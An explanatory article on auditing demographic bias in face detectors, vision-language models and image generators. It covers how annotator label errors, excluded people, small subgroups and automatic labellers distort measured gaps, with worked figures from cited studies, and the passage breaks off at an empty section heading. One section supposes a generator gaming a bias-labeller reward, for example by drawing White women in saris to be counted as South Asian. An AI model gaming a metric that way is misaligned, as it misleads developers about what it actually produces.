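Many auditors leave out people whose group is uncertain. When Xiang and colleagues compared FHIBE with older datasets, for example, they dropped people from COCO, MIAP and WIDER FACE if annotators had marked their gender, age or skin tone as unknown or "unsure".

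Excluding people who are not clearly visible can hide a gap completely. Suppose a detector misses 5% of clearly visible people and 40% of unclear ones, whatever their gender, and 30% of the women in a dataset are unclear but only 10% of the men. The detector misses 15.5% of all the women and 8.5% of all the men. If the auditor drops everyone who is unclear, both rates fall to 5% and the gap disappears. Whether the full 7-point gap counts as bias is debatable, because the detector misses women and men at the same rate when they are equally visible. But it still misses more of the women in this dataset, and readers of the audit would not learn that.

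Dropping people can also make a gap look larger. Chen and colleagues tested this on about 17 million American mortgage applications that included the applicants' self-reported race. They estimated each applicant's race from the racial make-up of their neighbourhood, and left out anyone whose most likely race had a probability below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%. It also made the method overstate the gaps between White and Black or Hispanic applicants even more, although the remaining labels should have been more accurate.

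Black and Hispanic applicants who lived mainly among people of their own race had lower approval rates than those who lived elsewhere. A strict threshold kept the first group and discarded the second, which made approval rates for Black and Hispanic applicants look lower than they were. An audit that keeps only faces with unanimous race labels could be skewed in a similar way, since annotators may agree most about people who look typical of their group, and a model may treat those people differently.

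Chen and colleagues propose counting each person fractionally instead. An applicant from a neighbourhood where 70% of people belong to the advantaged group counts as 0.7 of a person in that group and 0.3 in the other. In their two-neighbourhood example, this gives the true gap of 40 points because the lender treats everyone in the same neighbourhood alike. In the mortgage data, White applicants had higher approval rates than their Black and Hispanic neighbours, so fractional counting understated the gaps.

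An auditor could use annotators' votes to count people fractionally, so that someone with two votes for "Black" and one for "Latino" counts two-thirds toward the Black group and one-third toward the Latino group. A detector's output depends only on the photograph, so it would give the same result for two people with identical photographs, whatever their race. Fractional counting would therefore give the right gap between groups, as long as each fraction were the real probability that someone in such a photograph belongs to the group.

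The share of raters who place a person in a group is often a poor estimate of the probability that the person belongs to it. Raters recognised the multiracial people in the Chicago Face Database as multiracial only about 10% of the time, so fractional counting, which uses these shares as weights, would assign about a tenth of each person to the multiracial group on average. This is still probably better than a majority vote, which would assign almost none of them to it.

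### Counting how often a model shows a group

Some audits measure how often a group appears, for example in an image generator's pictures of surgeons. Two numbers describe the annotators' errors. Sensitivity is the share of the group's members whom annotators label as members, and specificity is the share of everyone else whom they correctly leave out. The observed share is then

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

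For generated pictures, the "true" share has to mean something like the labels that a large panel of careful annotators would choose.

If women make up 5% of the surgeons and the labels have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the observed share of women is 0.045 + 0.0475, or 9.25%. The auditor will report almost twice as many women as there are, and more than half of the people labelled as women will be men. The errors also make the difference between generators look smaller. If a second generator shows women in 10% of its pictures, the observed share is 13.5%, so it appears to show about one and a half times as many women as the first, when it actually shows twice as many.

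Rearranging the formula gives the true share:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first generator, the corrected share is 0.0425 / 0.85, or 5%. But when a group is rare, the corrected share depends heavily on specificity. If the auditor assumed a specificity of 0.97, it would be 7.2%. At 0.90, it would be an impossible −0.9%. A negative share is a clear sign that one of the numbers is wrong or that the sample is too small.

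### Correcting a gap with a checked sample

The simplest way to correct a measured gap is to check a random sample of labels from each labelled group, ideally by asking the people in the photographs. The auditor calculates *a* and *b* from these samples and divides the measured gap by *a* + *b* − 1. In the first example, 6.5 / 0.65 gives the true gap of 10 points.

A small sample makes this correction imprecise. If the auditor checks 100 people in each labelled group and finds *a* = 0.70 and *b* = 0.95, the 95% confidence interval for *a* + *b* − 1 runs from about 0.55 to 0.75. The corrected gap could then be from 8.7 to 11.8 points, and chance in the measured gap adds further uncertainty.

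This correction also assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to the model's errors. In the example with blurred women, it would widen a gap in the wrong direction from 5 points to 6. The auditor can avoid this by checking labels separately for people the detector found and people it missed. Among the people labelled as men, 8 of the 18 it missed and 12 of the 102 it found were women. Moving these women to the right group gives the true miss rates of 16% for women and 10% for men.

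Models usually make few errors, so a small random sample contains very few of them. The detector in that example missed 26 of 200 people, so a random sample of 20 would include only two or three of those it missed. It would make sense to check a much larger share of the people it missed than of the people it found, and then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

Auditors can measure bias without an accurate label for each person. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) proposes methods from a field called quantification, which estimate how many members of a group are in a sample. An auditor could estimate the share of women among the people a detector missed, then among the people it found, and use the two shares to calculate the gap between groups.

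*Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) addresses a related problem in which auditors know everyone's group but know the true outcome for only a few people. The method uses those few to predict the missing outcomes separately for each group. It builds the predictions so that the estimated fairness measures still approach their true values as the data grow, while including people with unknown outcomes makes the estimates more precise. Auditors who have outcomes for everyone but few checked group labels could try a similar strategy, but they would need a different method.

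Auditors may be unable to check the labels on even a small sample of scraped photographs, and error rates from another dataset are a poor replacement. Annotators who label studio portraits accurately may be much less accurate on holiday pictures. Even if they were equally accurate on both, *a* and *b* would change with the size of the groups.

Some researchers therefore use a model to find wrong labels. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) uses a model that compares images with text to score each face against two descriptions, such as "a photo of a woman" and "a photo without a woman". If the second fits better, the method treats the label as wrong. The method needs no extra training and could catch careless mistakes. But the model relies on appearance, as annotators do, so it will probably miss many of the wrong labels given to people who look like members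 of a group they don't identify with.

### How much can an auditor say without a checked sample?

Auditors who can't correct a gap can still work out the range of gaps that fit their data. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) study auditors who have two separate datasets. One contains a model's decisions and some clues to each person's group, such as surnames. The other contains the same clues and the actual groups, but no decisions. They prove that auditors generally can't determine the exact gap from these datasets, however large the datasets are, unless the clues perfectly predict either the group or the decision.

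To apply this to photographs, treat the annotators' label as the clue. Suppose annotators labelled 100 people A and 100 people B, and the model made 20 errors on the first group and 10 on the second, a measured gap of 10 points. The auditor also knows, from another source, that 10 people in each labelled group belong to the other one, but not which people they are. There are two extreme possibilities:

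| | Errors on people truly in A | Errors on people truly in B | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 people wrongly labelled A are among the model's errors, and none of those wrongly labelled B are | 10 | 20 | −10 points |
| None of the 10 people wrongly labelled A are among the model's errors, and all of those wrongly labelled B are | 30 | 0 | +30 points |

With nine out of ten labels correct in each group, an auditor can't tell from the data which group the model treats worse. If the labelling errors were unrelated to the model's errors, the true gap would be 12.5 points. The auditor can report that figure but should tell readers that it depends on this assumption. If fewer than five people in each labelled group were mislabelled, the true gap would be positive whatever the pattern of errors.

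Better clues give narrower ranges. Kallus and colleagues found wide ranges when they studied mortgage decisions using applicants' location or income as clues, and much narrower ones when they studied doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, using genetic data as a clue to race. They argue that even a wide range is useful as a warning against drawing conclusions from poor data. Adding assumptions can narrow the range. Assuming that group and outcome are unrelated among people with the same clues would give a single answer, but they consider this assumption often unrealistic.

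Researchers can test how informative such ranges are by hiding known group labels. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) does this with three standard datasets, including COMPAS. It compares the range of possible gaps with the true gap and with single estimates that rely on extra assumptions.

The worst cases in these ranges are usually implausible because they require the model to be wrong about every mislabelled person. An auditor who knows that unclear pictures cause both label errors and model errors could analyse clear and unclear pictures separately, which would often narrow the range. But an auditor needs some evidence about the errors, not just a hunch that they are probably random, to justify reporting a single number.

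### Small groups

When an audit divides people by several characteristics at once, label errors put more of them in the wrong group. If annotators are right about race for 90% of people, gender for 95% and age band for 75%, and their errors are independent, all three labels will be right for only 64% of people.

Mislabelled people from larger groups can also make up much of a small group. Suppose 1% of the people in a dataset are Black women over 60. If annotators recognise 90% of them and wrongly put 1% of everyone else in that group, more than half of the people labelled as older Black women will be someone else. If the errors are unrelated to the outcome, the measured gap between this group and the rest will be less than half its real size.

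Chance can also produce gaps between small groups. In the most detailed breakdown of FHIBE, the median group has only nine images. A detector that misses 5% of such images will miss at least one of the nine 37% of the time, and a single miss gives a miss rate of 11%. An auditor who compares the best and worst of a thousand such groups will find a large gap even if the detector's true miss rate is the same for all of them.

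To limit false alarms, Xiang and colleagues looked for the best- and worst-served groups only among those with at least ten people, and required stronger evidence the more pairs of groups they compared. With 100 groups there are 4,950 pairs, so a difference would need a p-value below about 0.00001 to count. These precautions prevent most false alarms, but they could also make the audit miss quite large gaps that affect small groups.

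Auditors can also calculate error margins that hold for many groups at once. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) describes a method by Cherian and Candès that does this by repeatedly resampling the data, so that auditors can flag groups with poor results and certify others as acceptable. None of these precautions deals with wrong labels. Collecting more images narrows the error margins, but the estimate will still be wrong if the labels are as bad as before.

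### Why did FHIBE and FACET give opposite results?

Two audits of the same model can disagree for reasons other than label errors. In *Reassessing demographic bias in face attribute classification* (Nemavhola, Viriri and Chibaya, 2026), three models predicted the race of faces by finding the most similar face in the same dataset and copying its label. The gap between the races with the highest and lowest accuracy was 11 to 13 points on FairFace but 47 to 49 points on UTKFace.

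The labels may be part of the reason, since UTKFace's "Others" category mixes very different groups. But FairFace is also roughly balanced by race, while UTKFace is not, and a method that copies the nearest face's label will tend to favour common groups. Accuracy on FairFace was only 26% to 27%, which leaves less room for a large gap. Nemavhola and colleagues' confidence intervals account only for chance in sampling faces, not for these differences between the datasets.

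FHIBE and FACET disagree about which group a model serves worse. Xiang and colleagues ran four person detectors, all trained on the same images, on both datasets. They measured recall, the share of people a detector finds, averaged over ten standards for how closely its box must fit the person. These are the results for the lightest and darkest skin tones in each dataset:

| Detector | FACET, lightest | FACET, darkest | FHIBE, lightest | FHIBE, darkest |
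|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Deformable DETR | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| DDOD | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

All four detectors did slightly better on lighter skin in FACET but slightly better on darker skin in FHIBE. An auditor with only one of these datasets would probably have reported the result with some confidence, because all four detectors agreed.

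FHIBE and FACET label skin tone differently. People in FHIBE chose their own tone from six colours. Gustafson and colleagues asked each of FACET's annotators to pick at least two neighbouring tones on the Monk scale. One person can therefore count in several groups, so the ten groups have about 134,000 entries for 49,500 people. This overlap blurs the differences between neighbouring tones.

FHIBE's labels aren't very reliable either. The people in the photographs and the project's checkers chose the same apparent skin tone for only about half the images, the lowest agreement for any characteristic they compared.

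Errors in these labels would normally shrink a gap rather than reverse it, but they could reverse it if they were related to the detector's mistakes. If FACET's annotators judged people in dim photographs to be darker than they are, and detectors missed more people in dim photographs, the groups labeled darkest would have lower recall even if skin tone itself made no difference. The gap in FACET is only one or two points, so a modest error of this kind might be enough to produce it.

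Xiang and colleagues looked for the explanation in the images instead, using FHIBE's annotations to predict how well the detectors would do on each one. Performance depended on body pose (such as lying down), whether people were hugging, the shape of the image, and how many of 33 body landmarks, such as elbows and ankles, were visible. Faster R-CNN did better when more landmarks were visible. Among images with many visible landmarks, its performance did not differ significantly between skin tones.

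This is good evidence that pose and hidden body parts, rather than skin tone itself, explain much of the gap in FHIBE. It is weaker evidence about why FACET shows the opposite, because FACET doesn't mark body landmarks. A non-significant result in part of a dataset could also mean that too few images were left to detect a small gap. The most likely explanation for the opposite results is that darker-skinned people appear in different kinds of photographs in the two datasets. Nearly 45% of FHIBE's images come from Africa, compared with an estimated 3% of FACET's.

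Gustafson and colleagues recorded the lighting on each person in FACET and how much of the person is hidden, so other researchers could compare detection rates across skin tones using only well-lit, fully visible people. If the gap between skin tones disappeared, lighting and hidden body parts would probably explain it, either by making people harder to detect or by changing how annotators judged their skin.

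## Can a model label the people in generated images?

An auditor could in principle trace some of the people in FACET and ask how they identify. A person in a generated image has no ancestry, pronouns or date of birth to report, so auditors can only judge a label by how viewers perceive the person, and they have to decide whose perception counts. If a company uses generated pictures in advertisements in Brazil, the labels should reflect how Brazilian viewers see the people in them. If someone asks for a picture of "a Filipino nurse", the nurse should look Filipino to that person. A face that half the viewers take for Latino and half for Middle Eastern has no single correct label.

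*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) audits eight image generators and describes faces as "male-coded" and "White-coded". The researchers used a classifier to label the faces, as many auditors do, because generators produce far more pictures than people can label. For example, *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of social bias in image generators, has 47,040 prompts and uses eight pictures for each. Testing one generator produces 376,320 pictures, and having three annotators label each picture would require more than 1.1 million judgements.

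### From crowd workers to BiasIG

BiasIG's labels trace back to the crowd workers who labelled FairFace. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Mini-InternVL, a small vision-language model, on 195,028 FairFace images, then used it to answer questions about the sex, race and age of the main person in each generated picture. FairFace has only 108,501 faces, so they probably used both the tight and the wide crop of many photographs.

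BiasIG reports that 94.7% of the people Stable Diffusion XL draws for "an attractive person" are White. Another model labelled them White after learning from crowd workers' votes about photographs, mostly from Flickr. It had only four races to choose from: White, Black, East Asian and South Asian. Luo and colleagues left out Latino because Latinos vary so much in appearance that labelling them by sight would rely on stereotypes. But the model will still give generated people who look Latino one of the four labels unless it labels them "unknown". If that label is usually "White", the White share will be too high. Luo and colleagues don't explain how they handled FairFace's Latino, Middle Eastern and Southeast Asian faces when they trained the model.

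The model was tested on 1,000 generated pictures that ten trained annotators had also labelled. Two of the annotators were Black, two White, one Latino, three Chinese, one Malaysian and one Indian. The model matched their race labels for 98.6% of the pictures, up from 74.3% before the extra training. It matched all their sex labels and 95.2% of their age labels.

This test used the annotators' consensus as the standard, so a model could at best equal it, yet Luo and colleagues conclude that the model surpasses "human-level consensus in ambiguous cases". They also don't report how often the annotators agreed, which would help show how many pictures were ambiguous. When the model repeatedly answers "unknown" during an audit, BiasIG discards the picture, so the results exclude some of the hardest cases.

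### How accurate is the FairFace classifier?

FairFace's creators also trained a classifier on their dataset, and many auditors use it to label generated faces. Kärkkäinen and Joo tested it on photographs from three other sources: tweets from France, Iraq, the Philippines and Venezuela, pictures from news organisations, and pictures of protests. Crowd workers had labelled these faces too. The table shows how often the classifier matched the workers' race labels, averaged over the three sources, in percent:

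| Workers' label | Trained on 9,000 faces | Trained on all of FairFace |
|---|---|---|
| White | 88.5 | 92.8 |
| Black | 75.6 | 81.5 |
| East Asian | 64.1 | 76.4 |
| Middle Eastern | 54.4 | 74.2 |
| Indian | 53.1 | 61.1 |
| Southeast Asian | 31.5 | 37.6 |
| Latino | 28.1 | 24.7 |

The classifier did much better on gender, matching the label for 95.7% of faces. For race, more training data helped with every group except Latinos, so a shortage of examples is probably not the main problem for them. The workers may have applied the label "Latino" so inconsistently that the classifier could learn little from it. The classifier probably often mislabelled Southeast Asians as East Asian, since it labelled 88.3% of all Asian faces as Asian of some kind. If it does equally badly on generated images, an auditor who uses it to count Latino people will miss about three out of four.

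Wei and colleagues report much better results for the FairFace classifier, with 97% accuracy for gender and about 90% for race. They tested it on the posed studio portraits of the Chicago Face Database, which are easier to label than pictures of protests. They also merged the races into White, Black, Asian and "Others", after finding that the classifier did substantially worse on Latino and Indian faces. With these categories, mistaking a Latino face for a Middle Eastern one no longer counts as an error, but the audit can't show whether a generator draws any Latino people.

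### What can a test with named groups prove?

Wei and colleagues also tested the classifier on generated faces. They gave the eight generators prompts such as "a photorealistic portrait of a young Asian female" and treated the words in each prompt as the correct labels. The classifier's gender labels almost always matched the prompt, and it hardly ever labelled an Asian face White.

This shows that the generators and the classifier associate similar features with Asian women. It is weaker evidence about the classifier's accuracy in the audit, which used prompts that named no group, such as "a photorealistic portrait of a sad person". A generator told to draw an Asian woman will probably make her look typically Asian, but a face generated without that instruction may be harder to classify. Accuracy on named groups is therefore more likely to overestimate accuracy in the audit than to underestimate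 it.

Generated images sometimes don't match their prompts, so a prompt can be an unreliable source of correct labels. When Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, asked the generator Qwen-Image for "a woman mover helping with relocation", every picture they sampled showed a man. An auditor who took "woman" as the correct label would count a labeller's accurate answer, "man", as a mistake.

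Wei and colleagues' main finding is that the emotion named in a prompt changes who appears in the images. Asking for a disgusted person, for example, raised the share of faces labelled White from 49.0% to 81.4%. To check whether the classifier could have caused such shifts, they tested it on faces that the generators were told to make White. It labelled 70% of the happy ones White, 72% of the angry ones and 80% of the disgusted ones. Wei and colleagues conclude that the classifier does not inflate the number of White faces under negative emotions, but it will count more White faces if it recognises them more often when they look disgusted. An improvement from 70% to 80% would raise a labelled share of 49% to 56%, so it could explain only a small part of the increase.

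The audit also leaves out people whose faces the software couldn't detect. Wei and colleagues replaced those pictures with new ones until they had 1,000 faces for each combination of generator and emotion. The software found no face in 29.1% of the pictures of fearful people made by one generator, Wan2.1. Fearful people often covered their faces with their hands.

Wei and colleagues had 19 volunteers each label 300 generated faces to test whether people do better than the classifier. The volunteers chose the race named in the prompt for 97% of Black faces, 96% of Asian faces and 89% of White faces. They labelled Middle Eastern faces "Indian" more often than "Middle Eastern", and chose "Latino" and "Middle Eastern" about equally often for Latino faces. Wei and colleagues argue that no classifier can reliably distinguish these groups using pictures alone.

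That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Wei and colleagues noticed that some generators draw "Indian" people who closely resemble their "Latino" ones, so the generators may be at fault. Feliciano's students identified most self-described Latino daters as Latino from real photographs, though the students had fewer groups to choose from. Wei and colleagues also found that Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces overlap in the FairFace classifier's internal representation, but this doesn't show that a different classifier would confuse them. The volunteers' answers do support a narrower conclusion. If people's labels for a set of pictures don't match the prompts or one another, nobody can use those pictures to prove that a classifier labels the three groups correctly.

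### Seven labellers and 6,000 pictures

*Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares automatic labellers with human ones on pictures generated from prompts that name no gender. The researchers wrote 100 prompts, such as "a photo of one real person who is a lawyer", covering professions, personalities, activities, objects and places. Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 each generated 20 pictures per prompt, 6,000 in total.

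Two annotators labelled every picture independently (kappa = 0.86) and then discussed their disagreements. They labelled 63.57% of the pictures male and 24.18% female. On average, 12.48% were unusable because they showed several people, nobody, or someone whose gender the annotators could not determine, for example because the face was hidden. The annotators could label a person who looked non-binary as "others", but Lyu and colleagues measured bias only between men and women because the automatic labellers had no other labels. They acknowledge that this risks marginalising non-binary people.

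The researchers scored each prompt by dividing the difference between the numbers of men and women by their sum. If a prompt produces 15 men and 5 women, the score is 10 / 20, or 0.5. A generator's bias score is the average over all prompts, which is 0 if every prompt gives equal numbers of men and women and 1 if every prompt gives only one gender. Based on the human labels, Stable Diffusion XL scored 0.752, Stable Diffusion 3 scored 0.730 and Dreamlike scored 0.631.

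The table shows the score each automatic labeller gave Dreamlike, and how well the labeller performed on all the pictures it could process. CLIP-Enhance is the researchers' own improved labeller.

| Labeller | Dreamlike's score (human labels: 0.631) | Usable pictures kept (%) | Unusable pictures removed (%) | Women labelled correctly (%) | Men labelled correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.600 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 90.2 | 97.5 |
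| CLIP-Prob | 0.801 | 19.1 | 98.1 | 94.3 | 99.7 |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 0.718 | 66.2 | 45.1 | 37.4 | 96.5 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.662 | 63.7 | 38.3 | 88.3 | 98.8 |
| Face++ | 0.594 | 97.9 | 71.2 | 77.1 | 98.1 |
| MiVOLO | 0.613 | 98.9 | 15.0 | 81.4 | 98.8 |
| FairFace | 0.596 | 98.4 | 71.6 | 88.3 | 98.7 |
| CLIP-Enhance | 0.628 | 97.5 | 82.9 | 92.4 | 99.0 |

CLIP-Prob labeled gender correctly in 98.2% of the pictures it kept, the highest accuracy of any method, yet it gave the worst estimates of bias. It overestimated Dreamlike's bias by 26.95% and ranked Dreamlike as more biased than Stable Diffusion 3, when the human labels showed the opposite. This happened because CLIP-Prob drops every picture for which CLIP's confidence is below 90%, which left only about three usable pictures per prompt. Small samples make a generator look biased even when all the labels are right. A generator that was equally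 likely to draw a man or a woman would have an average bias score of about 0.18 with 20 pictures per prompt, but 0.50 with three.

Ordinary CLIP doesn't filter out any pictures, so it assigns a gender even to those without a person. MiVOLO also kept most of the unusable pictures and mislabelled almost one woman in five, but its scores were within 3% of the human ones for all three generators. Some of its errors must have cancelled out, because it did worse on individual prompts. For Dreamlike, FairFace's average error per prompt was about half of MiVOLO's, so FairFace would be more useful to an auditor checking whether that generator produces pictures of female lawyers.

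Every labeller was more accurate for men than for women. Of the usable pictures, 27.6% showed women. With its error rates, FairFace would label about 25.3% of them as showing women (using the share formula from the section on label errors), which would make the generators look slightly more male-dominated than they are.

CLIP-Enhance combines the better parts of the other systems. It removes pictures in which a face detector finds no clear face, or in which the second-largest person takes up more than half as much space as the largest. It then crops the picture around the main person and uses CLIP to label that person's gender. Its bias scores differed from the human ones by 0.47% to 1.23%. But Lyu and colleagues based its design on errors made on the same 6,000 pictures they tested it on, so it could do worse on new ones.

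### Where people and models disagree

Much of the disagreement between labellers is about when to answer at all. Dai and colleagues showed two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL and GPT-5.4, pictures by Qwen-Image and asked which of two attributes each showed, such as "man" or "woman". The models could also answer "neither". These were their answers, in percent, for prompts that left the attribute open:

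| Answer | Qwen3-VL | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical attribute | 52.5 | 37.0 |
| Opposite attribute | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Neither | 42.0 | 59.6 |

Dai and colleagues chose prompts that tended to produce stereotypes, so these rates don't apply to ordinary prompts. With either labeller, an auditor would find that Qwen-Image drew the stereotype about ten times as often as its opposite. But the auditor would report stereotypes in more than half of the pictures with one labeller and in little more than a third with the other.

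Dai and colleagues also had 12 student volunteers rate 300 pictures from 0 to 5 for how strongly they showed a given stereotype. This task often depends on noticing race or gender, though it isn't the same as labelling them. The volunteers' average ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with Qwen3-VL's and 0.78 with those of another model, Gemma-4. The average correlation between two volunteers was only 0.65, but this doesn't mean that the models were better raters than the volunteers, because averaging 12 ratings removes much of the noise in individual judgements and makes the average easier to match.

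The models still differed from the volunteers' average by about one point per picture, and some differences were much larger. For a picture of someone driving a golf cart to help a guest at a resort, the volunteers gave an average of 4.25 for a racial stereotype, and Qwen3-VL gave 0. Dai and colleagues think that the volunteers noticed the combination of race and service work, while the model failed to detect it. Both models gave a picture of a woman in an office with hunting trophies on the wall 4 for a gender stereotype, apparently because of the trophies, but the volunteers gave it 0.42 because the hunter was a woman.

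In *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, Castleman and Korolova (2025) decided against automatic labels. Adultification is people's tendency to see Black girls as older and more mature than White girls of the same age. To test whether image generators show a similar bias, the researchers requested pictures of Black and White girls aged 10, 14 and 18. They tried labelling the pictures with CLIP and a language model, but found that neither described them faithfully. They don't report how often either method failed, so we can't compare these methods with the labellers in Lyu's study.

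Instead, 192 hired annotators in the United States, balanced by race and gender, judged the pictures, with six judgements per picture. In pictures generated from prompts for an 18-year-old, annotators rated the Black girls as 2.2 years older than the White girls for Meta's generator and 3.5 years older for Playground.

Human perception is the right standard here, but the annotators may be biased. Castleman and Korolova cite research in which people overestimated the ages of Black children. If their annotators did the same, some of the gap would come from the annotators rather than the pictures. This bias probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the annotators saw no significant age difference in pictures from another generator, FLUX. The researchers could have estimated the bias by mixing in photographs of real girls of known ages. The cost of human labeling also led them to leave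 out Asian and Latina girls.

### Labelling the training data

Automatic labellers also let researchers study the images that generators learn from. Girrbach and colleagues labelled people in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images. Wei and colleagues cite the study's finding that the way groups and words occur together in training data predicts a substantial part of the bias in image generators.

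With a collection this large, people can check only a small sample of the labels. They would learn more by sampling each labelled group separately, because a single random sample would include few people from the rare groups.

Using one labeller for both the training data and the generated pictures could also exaggerate the connection between them. For example, a labeller that tends to mistake women in lab coats for men will find too many male scientists in both, so the two results will agree partly because they contain the same mistake. Labelling the generated pictures with a different system, or with people, would help separate this effect from what the generator learned.

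### What if a generator learns to satisfy the labeller?

Luo and colleagues suggest that developers use BiasIG's scores as feedback and keep adjusting a generator or its prompts until the scores improve. The labeller's mistakes would then matter more than in an ordinary audit, because the generator could learn to get better scores by producing images that the labeller mislabels.

Suppose a developer rewards a generator for drawing equal numbers of White, Black, East Asian and South Asian people, as counted by a labeller. If the labeller tends to classify anyone in a sari as South Asian, the generator can earn the reward by putting White women in saris. The labels will be evenly split among the four groups, but human viewers will see hardly any more South Asian people than before. If the reward also depends on the labeller's confidence, the generator may learn to draw only the most typical-looking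 members of each group.

A comparison by Dai and colleagues shows why a second evaluator is useful, even though they didn't train a generator. They tried to make Qwen-Image's pictures less stereotypical by rewriting the prompts or by "steering", which shifts the numerical representation of a prompt away from the stereotype. They then scored each picture from 0 to 100, giving credit only if it still matched the original prompt and more credit if it was less stereotypical. Qwen3-VL rewrote the prompts and also judged the pictures, so Dai and colleagues had another model, InternVL3, judge the stereotypes in a subset. The table shows how much three methods changed the average score:

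| Method | Judged by Qwen3-VL | Judged by InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | +6.1 | −1.9 |
| Steering with the two attributes | +7.5 | +1.9 |
| Steering with two complete prompts | +13.5 | −2.5 |

All three improvements were statistically significant by Qwen3-VL's ratings, but none was by InternVL3's, so a developer who used only Qwen3-VL would have been much too confident in them. The improvements may still be real. InternVL3 also rated the pictures as less stereotypical after each change, but it had rated the originals as only mildly stereotypical, which left less room for improvement. For rewriting and for steering with complete prompts, that gain was outweighed by the loss of accuracy in following the original prompt. InternVL3 was also a worse guide to human opinion than Qwen3-VL, with a correlation of 0.46 between its ratings and the volunteers' average ratings.

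A second evaluator is less useful if it shares the first one's mistakes. The FairFace classifier would be a poor check on BiasIG's labeller, because both learned from the same crowd workers' votes. InternVL3 is not fully independent of Qwen3-VL either, since it contains a language model from the Qwen family. A panel of people from the generator's intended audience would be a better check, and could label just a sample of the pictures. With 500 pictures from before the training and 500 from after it, the margin of error for a group that makes up a quarter of the people would be about 4 percentage points in each set, which is precise enough to detect whether the generator has learned to draw saris instead of South Asian people.

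## Can these labels show what a large model values?

Many auditors show a vision-language model pictures of people, ask the same question about each person and compare the answers. If the model guesses lower salaries for people labelled Black, it is tempting to conclude that it has a low opinion of Black people. An auditor needs five steps to get there, and each can fail:

1. Someone labels the people in the pictures. The label may be wrong, or it may record how people identify when the model can respond only to how they look.
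2. The model detects some cue. The auditor assumes that the cue is race, but it could be a hairstyle, a uniform or a blurred background.
3. The model's answers differ. The cue may be the reason, but so may chance or the order of the answer options.
4. The auditor averages the answers by label. The average can hide opposite effects in different occupations, and it usually leaves out the pictures that the model refused to judge.
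5. The auditor infers a value or attitude. But an attitude should show up in more than one kind of question, and the model may only be repeating a statistical pattern, such as that men earn more on average.

### How clothing can create or hide a gap

Suppose an auditor has 500 portraits labelled White and 500 labelled Black, and asks a model whether each person earns more than $100,000. The model answers "yes" for 60% of people in suits and 20% of everyone else, whatever their race. If half the White people wear suits but only a quarter of the Black people do, it answers "yes" for 40% of the White people and 30% of the Black people. The auditor finds a gap of 10 percentage points, although changing someone's race would not change any answer. Setting and image quality can have the same effect, for example if more of the White people posed in offices with professional lighting.

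Clothing can also hide a bias. Suppose the model answers "yes" for 60% of White people in suits and 20% of White people in other clothes, and 10 points less often for Black people in the same clothes. If half of the Black people wear suits but only a quarter of the White people do, the model will answer "yes" for 30% of each group, and the auditor will find no gap.

Comparing only people in suits would solve both problems, but real auditors don't know in advance which features matter. Xiang and colleagues found that face detectors did better on people who use "she" than on people who use "he". For one detector, RetinaFace, this was partly because bald heads are harder to detect. They could discover this only because FHIBE records people's hair.

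Auditors can control some of these features by choosing a different kind of picture:

| Pictures | What stays the same between groups | What can still differ | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs | Only the question | Clothing, setting, expression, image quality | Self-report or annotators |
| Real photographs with edited faces | Clothing, setting, pose, lighting | Apparent age, expression, hair, editing errors | The instruction to the editor |
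| Generated people in matched pairs | Whatever the auditor matches, such as age and gender | Clothing, expression, the generator's own stereotypes | The prompt |

More control also narrows what an audit tests. In the first example, an audit with edited faces would correctly show that race does not affect the model's ratings. But if a bank used that model on the original portraits, the model would still rate the Black people lower on average, and the audit would not detect this.

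### CLIP and BLIP-2 on natural photographs

In Xiang and colleagues' tests, CLIP gave a gender-neutral label to 69% of the people who use "he" and 38% of those who use "she". CLIP learned from captioned pictures on the web, and people who write captions may mention gender more often when they describe a woman. CLIP may therefore be repeating their habit, so the difference doesn't necessarily show that CLIP itself treats men as the default.

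CLIP also relied heavily on hair. It made the fewest gender errors for people with stereotypical hairstyles and often misgendered people who use "he" and have long hair. Perceived labels could have hidden some of these errors, because an auditor would have counted CLIP's answer as correct whenever annotators also mistook a long-haired man for a woman.

In one test, Xiang and colleagues used CLIP to classify the scenes in photographs, then covered the person in each photograph and ran it again. Covering the person made CLIP more accurate on indoor scenes and less accurate on outdoor ones, so a visible person seems to make CLIP more likely to classify a scene as outdoor. The effect was especially strong for people of African ancestry. Because the background stayed the same, differences in where people took their photographs can't easily explain the change. CLIP also classified scenes as rural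 more often when they showed people of African or Asian ancestry, but this is harder to interpret, since more of those people may have photographed themselves in the countryside.

BLIP-2 answers questions about images in words. When Xiang and colleagues asked it about people's occupations, it sometimes gave harmless answers such as "teacher", but also "prostitute", "drug dealer" and "thief", in patterns that followed stereotypes about gender and ancestry. They also asked what crime a person had committed, which a photograph can't show. BLIP-2 gave toxic responses more often for people of African or Asian ancestry, people with darker skin and people who use "he". Calling a stranger a thief is wrong whatever the person's ancestry, so that answer is a failure even without a comparison between groups. A comparison is needed to argue that ancestry affected the answers, and clothing and setting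 could still explain the differences between groups.

CLIP dates from 2021 and BLIP-2 from 2023, so these results reveal little about the chatbots people use now.

### What changes when only the face changes?

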